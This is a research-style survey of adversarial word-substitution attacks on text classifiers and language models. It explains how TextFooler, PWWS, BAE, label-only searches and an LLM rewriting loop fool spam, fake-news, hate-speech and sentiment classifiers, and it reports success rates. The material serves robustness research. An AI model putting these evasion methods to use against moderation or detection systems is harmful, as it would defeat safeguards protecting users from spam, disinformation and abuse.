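# Adversarial text attacks on classifiers and the similarity constraints meant to keep them natural

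## What an adversarial text must change and what it must keep

An adversarial text is an input edited so that a text classifier gives it the wrong label, while a human reader would still give it the original one. Text classifiers sort writing into classes. For example, a spam filter separates spam from other email, and a sentiment classifier marks reviews as positive or negative. Researchers build adversarial texts partly because spammers and propagandists have reasons to build them too, and partly because the failures show what a classifier has learned. No program can directly check how a person would read the edited text, so most attacks instead score how similar it is to the original and discard any edit that scores too low.

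*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-sentence film review as an example: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target classifier (the model under attack) correctly labelled it negative. The paper's program, TextFooler, then replaced three words, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier switched its label to positive. The new wording is a little stiffer and less scornful, but readers would still recognize the review as negative.

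Write F for the classifier, x for the original text and x_adv for the edited one. Jin and colleagues count x_adv as a success if

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x_adv) ≥ ε.

Sim is a function that takes two texts and returns a number between 0 and 1, and ε is a threshold that the attacker picks. Anyone can verify the first condition by running the classifier. The second is the similarity constraint, and its usefulness depends on which function is used for Sim. Neither condition involves a human reader, so if Sim scored "an amazing film" and "an awful film" above ε, that swap would satisfy the constraint.

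*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) states the same idea more generally. An attack has a goal function, which tests whether the classifier failed in the desired way, and a list of constraints, each of which a pair of texts either passes or fails. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). If the classifier has only two classes, these goals are the same.

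Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can use the model's internals to compute which words matter most. TextFooler and many similar attacks assume black-box access: the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit texts and get back the predicted label with a confidence score. A real service might give less access than this. It might return only the label, as *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out, and it might also limit the number of queries.

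### Why a limit that works for pictures fails for sentences

The definition comes from image recognition, where researchers first noticed the phenomenon. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the original and the altered picture can seem identical to the human eye and still receive different labels. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can nudge every number slightly, and the usual rule puts a ceiling on the largest nudge:

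‖x − x_adv‖∞ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the biggest change at any single point of the grid. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the permitted region a "max norm box" around the original. (In this formula ε caps a difference. In the text formula it sets a minimum similarity.)

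This rule is also a stand-in for human perception, and not a very good one. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses it because "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously, but acknowledges that such distances measure perceived similarity poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet counts as a large change for most pictures. When ε is small enough, though, the rule's only error is to exclude many changes that nobody would notice. Any change it allows leaves the picture looking like the original, so the correct label stays the same.

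Unlike pixel values, words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change "good" by one per cent, and every change is visible on the page. The number of changed characters is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since "the film is now worth seeing" and "the film is not worth seeing" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Xu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who keeps an image visually similar also preserves its label, while an attacker who changes text has to preserve the label separately, and fluency as well, because a single changed word can make a sentence incoherent.

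### Four constraints

Because there is no single distance to rely on, Morris and colleagues sort the constraints that attacks place on their edits into four kinds. For each kind, they give an edited version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | Edit that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | The line now makes a different comparison |
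| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | The verb form is wrong |
| Overlap | "compare" garbled beyond recognition, "summer's" spelt "5umm3r's" | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | A reader may suspect that someone altered the line |

Overlap is the only constraint a program can measure exactly, for instance by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. It suits attackers willing to misspell words. Grammar matters to someone who wants a plagiarised paper to pass a plagiarism checker and then a human marker. Non-suspicion depends on the setting, because a sentence that passes in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic article.

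Not every attack is designed to meet all four constraints. Attacks that misspell words don't preserve grammar, and those that paraphrase whole sentences sacrifice overlap with the original text. Word-substitution attacks, which replace words one at a time with supposed synonyms, are presented as meeting all four, but Morris and colleagues found that two prominent ones often fail to.

### Label, meaning and naturalness

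People can judge an edited text on three separate criteria. Label preservation means that people would still put the text in the same class. Meaning preservation means that people think it says the same thing as the original. Naturalness means that it reads like unaltered human writing. Authors often substitute one criterion for another, usually by assuming that a text with the same meaning must keep its label.

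A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label. Morris and colleagues describe an exception, a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label, in which case the classifier's output should change too.

A text's correct label often stays the same when its meaning changes. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) attacked a fake-news detector with a program that placed an FBI assistant director at the Pentagon and changed Republicans "backing Trump" to Republicans "backing Obama". An article altered this way makes different false claims, but it is still fake news. They suggest that, for some purposes, it may be enough for people and the classifier to disagree about the class, even if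 the new text is not a paraphrase of the old one.

How much a text's meaning can change before its correct label changes depends on the task. Jin and colleagues describe a classifier that must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running but not that a girl is running, so replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the right answer. In a film review, the same replacement would not change whether the review is positive or negative.

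Whether an edited text reads naturally is a separate question from whether it keeps the original's meaning and correct label. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" gives a fluent review with the opposite verdict. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of the reverse. The original review complained of "terrible acting" and mentioned "the one part I considered slightly funny". The edited version has "horrific acting" and "the one part I regarded slightly funny", and the classifier went from 78.0% confidence in "negative" to 59.8% confidence in "positive". The review is still clearly negative, but "regarded" needs an "as" after it, and a careful reader would notice the error.

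An adversarial text is valid if it meets the stated constraints when people judge it, not only when programs do. Papers use the word "valid" differently. Jin and colleagues call a text valid if it satisfies their formula. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, use "validity" for label preservation alone and treat naturalness as a separate requirement.

### When it matters that a text looks untouched

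Whether adversarial text needs to sound natural depends on who reads it after it gets past the classifier. Fake news, for example, has to persuade its readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an edited news item that got past a detector using invented names such as "Donald Hobo", and argue that such an item is no real threat because its readers would not believe it. The same goes for a phishing email in strange English.

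Other readers are on the attacker's side. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade an automatic copyright check. The viewers tolerate cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, an illegally distributed PDF whose readers know that someone has altered it and do not care as long as the meaning is the same. In this case, the attack must preserve meaning, but naturalness hardly matters.

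The formal definition also does not fit spam written from scratch. Spammers can write any message that delivers the advertisement, so there is no original x to compare it with. A similarity constraint makes sense only when the attacker starts from a particular text and wants to keep it. Even then, the attacker seldom needs the change to be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would strictly require that and found no compelling example.

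### Turning similarity into a number

To compute Sim, attacks turn texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A word vector represents one word, often with 200 or 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. A sentence encoder is a model that represents a whole text, of any length, as a vector of one fixed size. These attacks usually use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google released in 2018.

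The standard way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. In a simplified example with two entries per vector, let u = (4, 3) and v = (3, 4). The numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, or an angle of about 16 degrees. For u and (−3, 4), the numerator is zero, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. For u and (8, 6), the cosine is 1 because the second vector points the same way, even though it is twice as long.

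Some attacks set a maximum distance between vectors instead of a minimum cosine. Morris and colleagues show that the two rules are equivalent for vectors scaled to length 1, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. Scaled to length 1, the first pair above becomes (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96.

What cosine similarity measures depends on how the sentence vectors are made. The crudest method averages the vectors of a sentence's words. This discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector and a cosine of 1.

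### The test collections

Most experiments on these attacks use the same few public datasets. The first four in the table below are ordinary classification tasks. SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) and MultiNLI test textual entailment, as in the example of the running kid. The classifier decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The average lengths come from Jin and colleagues.

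| Dataset | Material and classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews, positive or negative | 152 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs based on image captions | 8 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from speech, fiction and government reports | 11 |

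The length of a text affects how hard it is to attack and how much each edit changes it. Replacing one word changes an eighth of a typical SNLI text but less than half a per cent of a typical IMDB review. A long review also gives the attacker many more words to try replacing.

### From misspellings to synonyms

Several early attacks, from 2017 and 2018, changed characters to misspell words so that the classifier no longer recognised them, and relied on human readers to mentally correct the spelling. An attack from 2016 had already replaced whole words, but without regard for meaning, and Alzantot and colleagues describe its output as incoherent. In 2018 two groups working in parallel tried to preserve the meaning. Alzantot and colleagues took replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They then used a language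 model, which estimates how probable a string of words is, to discard candidates that did not fit the context. Allowed to change up to 20% of the words, their attack fooled the classifier on 97% of the IMDB reviews it tried. On SNLI, where they edited only the short hypothesis and allowed changes to 25% of its words, the success rate was 70%. Kuleshov and colleagues compared whole texts, requiring the averaged word vectors of the old and new versions to be close together. For reviews and news, they also required a language model to give the two versions similar probabilities, within a factor of about seven. They dropped this second check for spam because the messages were often too malformed for the language model to be useful. Neither group compared the two texts with a trained sentence encoder, as TextFooler did in 2019 with USE.

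## How a word-substitution attack finds a misclassified text

Edits chosen in advance may not change a good classifier's predictions. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT, to recognise spam text messages. They then altered a few spam messages by replacing letters with digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), inserting stray spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. The classifier still labelled every message as spam.

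A word-substitution attack sends the classifier many slightly different versions of a text, compares the responses and builds on the edits that make a wrong label more likely.

### TextFooler's search

TextFooler ranks the words in a text by how much the classifier relies on them, then replaces them in that order. To rank them, it deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how the confidence scores change.

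Write y for the correct label, F_y(x) for the classifier's confidence that text x has that label, and x∖w for the text without the word w. If the shortened text still gets label y, Jin and colleagues define the importance of w as the drop in confidence:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w).

If the deletion changes the label to another class z, they add the rise in confidence in z:

I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)] + [F_z(x∖w) − F_z(x)].

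In an invented example, a two-class classifier is 95% confident that the review "a tedious film with wooden acting" is negative.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.40 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| wooden | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| acting | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| a, with | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Deleting "tedious" raises confidence in "positive" from 0.05 to 0.60, which flips the label. With two classes, confidence in the new label rises by as much as confidence in the old one drops, so a flip doubles the word's importance score. A deletion that leaves 0.51 confidence in "negative" scores 0.44, while one that leaves 0.49 scores 0.92. With more classes, the rise and the drop can differ.

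*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), which attacks classifiers of Bangla text, gives infinite importance to any word whose deletion changes the label, so such words always come first. A summary of TextFooler in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) leaves out the separate case for label changes and uses the simple drop throughout.

After ranking the words, TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them often makes the sentence ungrammatical. For the most important remaining word, it then collects up to 50 candidate replacements, the nearest words in a set of counter-fitted embeddings. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that lower the sentence's USE similarity below the threshold ε, and runs the classifier only on the remaining candidates.

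If any of the remaining replacements change the label, TextFooler picks whichever of those has the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label, if any reduces it, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the word list without changing the label.

Suppose the surviving candidates for "tedious" are "boring", "tiresome" and "laborious", and they lower confidence in "negative" to 0.97, 0.84 and 0.66. TextFooler keeps "laborious". For "wooden", suppose "oaken" lowers the confidence to 0.31 and "timbered" to 0.44. Both flip the label, so TextFooler picks the one that USE rates as keeping the sentence closer to the original. If that is "timbered", the attack returns "a laborious film with timbered acting". It has used 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions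 and five for the candidates. The review still sounds negative, but hardly anyone would phrase it that way.

TextFooler picks the substitutions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label until one can flip the label. If several can, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. It never directly minimises the number of changed words, and it does not go back to check whether an earlier change was necessary, so "laborious" stays even if "timbered" alone would have fooled the classifier.

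### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier for each dataset and attacked 1,000 test texts from each. They used a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, which was among the strongest text classifiers of 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
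| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

TextFooler changed about three words in a typical MR sentence, nine in a news item and thirteen in an IMDB review. The number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the text's length, at about five to eight per word. Older kinds of neural network did worse than BERT, and one misclassified every attacked IMDB review after TextFooler had changed 3.5% of the words.

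Jin and colleagues tested the attack on a set of news articles averaging 885 words. They found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake but much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what a spreader of fake news would need.

After-attack accuracy and attack success rate describe the same result, but not all papers calculate success rate the same way. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, divide the number of successful attacks by the number of texts the classifier originally got right. On MR, TextFooler lowers accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, so its success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* divides by all the test texts, including those the classifier already got wrong, which gives 74.5% for the same attack.

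To find out how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's after-attack accuracy was then 68.3% instead of 11.5% on MR, 80.8% instead of 12.5% on AG News, and 59.2% instead of 4.0% on SNLI. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore depends on which words are changed. The test does not show whether a random order would lower accuracy as much if the attack could change more words.

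TextFooler remains a standard test of robustness, partly because TextAttack, the software library that many researchers rely on, offers little support for newer methods. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) gives this reason for using it alongside two other attacks from 2018 and 2019. Ahmed and colleagues also chose TextFooler as a baseline for Bangla, together with BAE, a 2020 attack that gets its replacements from a masked language model. BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time, and both baselines were more effective than the paper's own attacks, which were more tightly constrained.

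### Greedy and genetic search

TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning that for each word it takes the replacement that looks best at that moment and never reconsiders it. This saves many queries. If each of ten words can be left alone or replaced with one of 50 candidates, there are 51¹⁰ possible texts, or about 10¹⁷, and a greedy search tries at most 500 of them. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *LBA* that each fixed choice shrinks the set of combinations still open to the search, which may then miss a better text. For example, two replacements that do little separately might flip the label together, and a greedy search may never try that pair.

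A genetic search works on many edited texts at once and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues used one in their 2018 attack. GAversary, a recent version from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), stores each edited text as a list of changes. For "green grapes are very tasty", one list might contain two changes, word 2 to "apples" and word 4 to "highly".

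GAversary starts with a population of such lists, each with up to five random changes. (The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another.) It submits every edited text to the classifier and measures the gap between the scores for the correct class and the wrong one. Lists with a smaller gap are more likely to become parents. To make a child, the program copies each change from two parents with a probability of one half. If one parent changes "grapes" to "apples" and the other changes "tasty" to "delicious", the child may inherit both changes, one or neither.

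The program also mutates the lists. It picks a word at random, finds replacements that suit the surrounding words and keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label, given the changes already on the list. The new generation replaces the old, and the cycle repeats until a text fools the classifier or the program reaches its maximum number of generations. A weak list can survive for a while and a later mutation can overwrite an earlier change, so the search is less likely than a greedy one to get stuck.

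On MR, GAversary cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. BAE cut it to 36.5%, and A2T, a 2021 attack built to be fast, cut it to 59.8%. GAversary changed more of the words (20.7%, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T) and used more queries (133, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T). On AG News, GAversary only cut accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, but the other two attacks reduced it even less.

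These numbers are not evidence that genetic search is better, because GAversary has no similarity constraint and no part-of-speech filter. It optimizes only for misclassification, so any resemblance to the original comes from the choice of candidates. Singh and colleagues recommend it for stress tests in which fidelity to the text matters less. Some of its output is ungrammatical. The mutation step is meant to skip stop words, but one edited review has passion and sorrow that "cascade over per screen".

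Earlier comparisons between attacks don't isolate the effect of the search. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler fooled an older neural network on 99.7% of IMDB reviews while changing 5.1% of the words, compared with 97% and 14.7% for the 2018 genetic attack. The two attacks used different candidate words and different limits, so the difference in results may not come from the search. A fair comparison has to hold both fixed, as experiments described later in this report do.

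### When the attacker gets only a label

Both kinds of search described so far need confidence scores. If the service returns only the label "negative", deleting "wooden" from the example review gives the same result as deleting "film", so the search can't rank the words by their effect. Soft-label attacks use confidence scores, while hard-label attacks use only the label.

Many label-only attacks get around the problem by first replacing random words with random synonyms until the label changes, even if the text then reads badly. They then try to bring the text closer to the original by restoring original words or finding closer synonyms, using each query to check whether the label is still wrong. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this approach "outside-in" and argue that it wastes queries on texts far from the original.

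Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on BERT with a fixed number of queries. The table gives the results for MR. HLA is a genetic label-only attack from 2021, and LBA is Guo and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack | Success, 50 queries | Words changed | Success, 150 queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (scores) | 14% | 11% | 73% | 15% |
| HLA (label only) | 91% | 31% | 95% | 24% |
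| LBA (label only) | 91% | 14% | 95% | 12% |

The label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler even though they have less information. This is because TextFooler uses about 20 of its first 50 queries to rank the words of a typical MR sentence, and it rejects candidates that fail the similarity constraint. The label-only attacks begin with random replacement, which has a part-of-speech filter but no minimum sentence similarity. They all share this starting routine, so their success rates are identical, but they differ in how much of the original text they recover afterwards.

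LBA does this by random sampling. At each step it takes one of the words that the starting routine changed and proposes another synonym for it. Before spending a query, it scores the proposal x′ against the original x as

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x).

A is higher for positions in the text that have often been involved in earlier label changes. Q is a weighted sum of four quantities: the reduction in changed words (weight 0.50), USE similarity (0.25), grammatical errors (0.15) and how predictable the wording is to the language model GPT-2 (0.10). LBA is likely to accept a proposal that scores well compared with the current text, but it sometimes accepts a worse one. It can also change the same word several times, so it can revise early choices.

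Programs compute all four quantities in Q. As in every other attack in this section, no person judges a text during the search. Guo and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, asked people about the texts only afterwards. The programs can accept unnatural wording. To fool a language model, LBA edited a restaurant review that praised "top notch" service, replacing "notch" with "buttocks".

PivotAttack instead starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that keeps the classifier's decision from changing. To test a set, it keeps those words, randomly blanks out others and counts how often the label stays the same. If 18 of 20 blanked versions keep the label, the estimate is 0.9. This frequency over many queries substitutes for a confidence score, which a single label doesn't provide. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest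 estimate but fell short of the threshold, so the program added "character", and the pair met the threshold.

PivotAttack uses its queries on the sets whose ranking is still in doubt, because testing every set equally often would use them up. It gives priority to the smallest set that passes and replaces the words in it with synonyms. For each word, it chooses the synonym that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. Liang and colleagues report that, with 100 queries per text, it generally beat seven earlier label-only attacks.

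OASIS searches for a good combination of existing attacks. Chen and colleagues noticed that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts, and that a weaker attack may succeed where stronger ones fail. They therefore run three different attacks in a row from a pool of seven, which gives 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences. They use a genetic search over these sequences, rather than over lists of word changes, to find one with a high success rate and few changed words. They run the search on BERT with 100 MR sentences, then use the chosen sequence for every other dataset and classifier. Each attack in the sequence starts from the original text with whatever queries remain. OASIS accepts a result only if the classifier's label is wrong, the share of changed words is low enough and the sentence similarity is high enough.

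*SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that both kinds of attack, even the label-only kind, may need more queries than a real service would allow. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead edits a text to fool their own model and hopes that it fools the target too. TextFooler's texts transferred poorly between film-review classifiers. Two older networks correctly labelled 84% and 85% of the IMDB reviews edited to fool BERT, not far below their normal accuracy of about 90%. On SNLI, where the texts are much shorter, two other networks labelled only 58% and 55% correctly.

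### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without any training for the task if the user gives it the text and an instruction, such as to say whether a review is positive or negative. Guo and colleagues attacked three chat models set up this way, with 50 queries for each MR sentence and 200 for each Yelp review. All the label-only attacks again had the same success rates, and the shares of changed words reported are for LBA.

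| Model | MR: success | MR: words changed | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

GPT-4o was harder to fool than the two small models, and LBA had to change more words to succeed. The exact model is uncertain because the paper lists a version of GPT-4o mini whose name belongs to a text-to-speech product. On Yelp, all three models were harder to fool than BERT, which the same attacks fooled 97% of the time with the same number of queries.

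Training a language model for the specific task appears to help it resist attacks. Liang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without such training. They describe the model as highly vulnerable without the training and robust with it, although PivotAttack was still the most effective attack against the trained model.

Small edits can also fail almost completely. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. One attack they used, PromptAttack, prompts a language model to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase. Its success rate was between 0% and 1.2% on every dataset. Sultana and colleagues attribute this to PromptAttack not working out why the classifier chose its label. The much higher success of LBA's guided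 search fits that explanation, but the tasks also differ, and a hateful message may be harder to disguise with synonyms than a film review.

Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, supplies the guidance but does not substitute word by word. One language model explains why the target chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth rates the result's similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails to fool the target or its rating is too low, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of the texts against GPT-4o, depending on the dataset, and on 61% to 100% against Llama 3. On GPT-4o it cost about seven cents per text.

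All the language models in these experiments date from March 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

A language model that rates similarity can also miss changes that a human reader would notice. Static Deceptor, a simpler version of the attack, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions. It fooled Llama 3 on 74% of the messages in one spam collection, compared with 64% for Dynamic Deceptor. But when Sultana and colleagues read Static Deceptor's rewrites, they found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama 3, which also rated similarity, had still given these rewrites high scores.

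## Where the replacement words come from

A word-substitution attack can only choose among the candidates it has collected, so a poor list produces poor texts however good the search is. Attacks get candidates from four main sources. The first is a synonym database, and the second is the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. The other two both use a masked language model, which has learned to predict hidden words from their context. The attack runs the model with the original word either hidden or left in place.

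### Synonyms from WordNet

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their replacement words from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and the synonyms for each sense. Their attack, PWWS, pools the synonyms for all of a word's senses and picks the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It skips words that have no synonyms. It also replaces names with other names of the same type, so a city in a business story might become the most frequently mentioned city among those that never appear in business stories.

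PWWS cut one neural network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 84.9% to 2.0% by replacing 3.4% of the words. In one positive review, it changed "funny" to "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell", and the label switched to negative. A reviewer who calls a film laughable usually means that it is bad, though the word can also mean "causing laughter".

Pooling a word's senses also lets in synonyms that change the meaning of the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022) illustrate this in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* with the review "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, "recommend" can mean expressing a good opinion of something (synonym "commend") or pushing for something (synonyms "urge" and "advocate"). Only "commend" keeps the reviewer's meaning, but PWWS would consider all three.

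To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 AG News texts with which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier. Other researchers had generated the texts with TextAttack, whose version of PWWS leaves out the name swaps and doesn't filter for meaning or grammar. A program assigned a WordNet sense to each original word, and Chiang and Lee compared the replacement with the synonyms for that sense.

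Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. About 3.8% were inflected or derived forms of the original word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend". An appendix to the paper gives different figures for the same replacements, with 16.2% right-sense synonyms, 73.2% wrong-sense synonyms, 3.9% inflected or derived forms, and 6.7% in none of these categories. Chiang and Lee do not explain the discrepancy, but about three quarters of the replacements were wrong-sense synonyms by either count.

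Some of these texts are barely intelligible. PWWS changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". In another story, a substitution changed a scientist's analysis of a politician's blood into an analysis of his lineage.

### Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings

TextFooler takes its candidates from word vectors. Ordinary word vectors would be a risky source because words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts and so get similar vectors. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive" (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016, *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*).

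Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos θ, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then adds up three kinds of penalty:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d)
- for each pair of synonyms, d
- for each pair of words that started close together, max(0, d_new − d_old).

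Suppose two antonyms have a cosine of 0.8, so d = 0.2. Their penalty is 0.8, and it falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles. Two synonyms with the same cosine have a penalty of 0.2, which falls to zero only when the vectors point the same way. The third penalty limits how far neighbouring vectors move apart, which preserves most of the information about word use in the original vectors. A program adjusts the vectors in small steps to reduce the total penalty, which takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

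After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and could not replace "expensive" in a sentence. The neighbours of "British" are "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", which are related words rather than synonyms.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on word pairs that people had rated for similarity. For a set of vectors called Paragram-SL999, counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.69 to 0.74. The average human rater's correlation with the combined ratings was 0.78. Antonyms from WordNet alone produced this gain, and adding synonym pairs did not increase it. According to TextAttack, TextFooler uses the counter-fitted Paragram-SL999 vectors.

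Counter-fitting is good at removing antonyms, but it cannot supply 50 synonyms for every word. Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, which is less than one synonym per word on average. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word it tries to replace, so most of them cannot be listed synonyms.

Each word also has only one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A list of neighbours for "poor" may contain "broke", which can describe a person but not restaurant service.

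### Predictions from a masked language model

Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, searches for words that suit the sentence. It hides the word to be replaced and uses BERT, a masked language model, to predict the 50 most likely words for the gap. It can also add a gap beside a word and fill it with one of BERT's predictions.

A word that fits the gap may not mean the same thing as the original. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that if BAE hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad". BAE relies on USE to reject such candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that USE scores antonyms about as high as synonyms.

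CLARE, the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, also hides words, but besides replacing a word it can insert one ("I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend") or merge two into one ("New York" becomes "York"). It keeps every word that has a probability above 0.005 under the language model and a high enough sentence similarity, rather than a fixed number of predictions. According to Chiang and Lee, about 42 words per gap pass the probability test.

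BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place when it uses BERT to generate replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, explain why with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", BERT could just as easily predict "dog". With "cat" visible, the predictions should stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the word in place also saves time, because BERT can process the sentence once and return candidates for every position.

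Leaving the word visible does not reliably exclude antonyms, so BERT-Attack removes them with a dictionary when it attacks sentiment classifiers. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing them takes more work. If a word has two pieces and BERT-Attack takes 48 predictions for each, there are 48² = 2,304 combinations. The attack keeps the ones to which BERT assigns the highest probability.

Chiang and Lee classify BERT-Attack as hiding the word and BAE as leaving it visible, but the papers that introduced the attacks describe the opposite. Li, Zhang and colleagues make the same mistake about BERT-Attack. Chiang and Lee's candidate counts are still correct, because they ran BERT both ways themselves, but the mistake affects which attack each count applies to.

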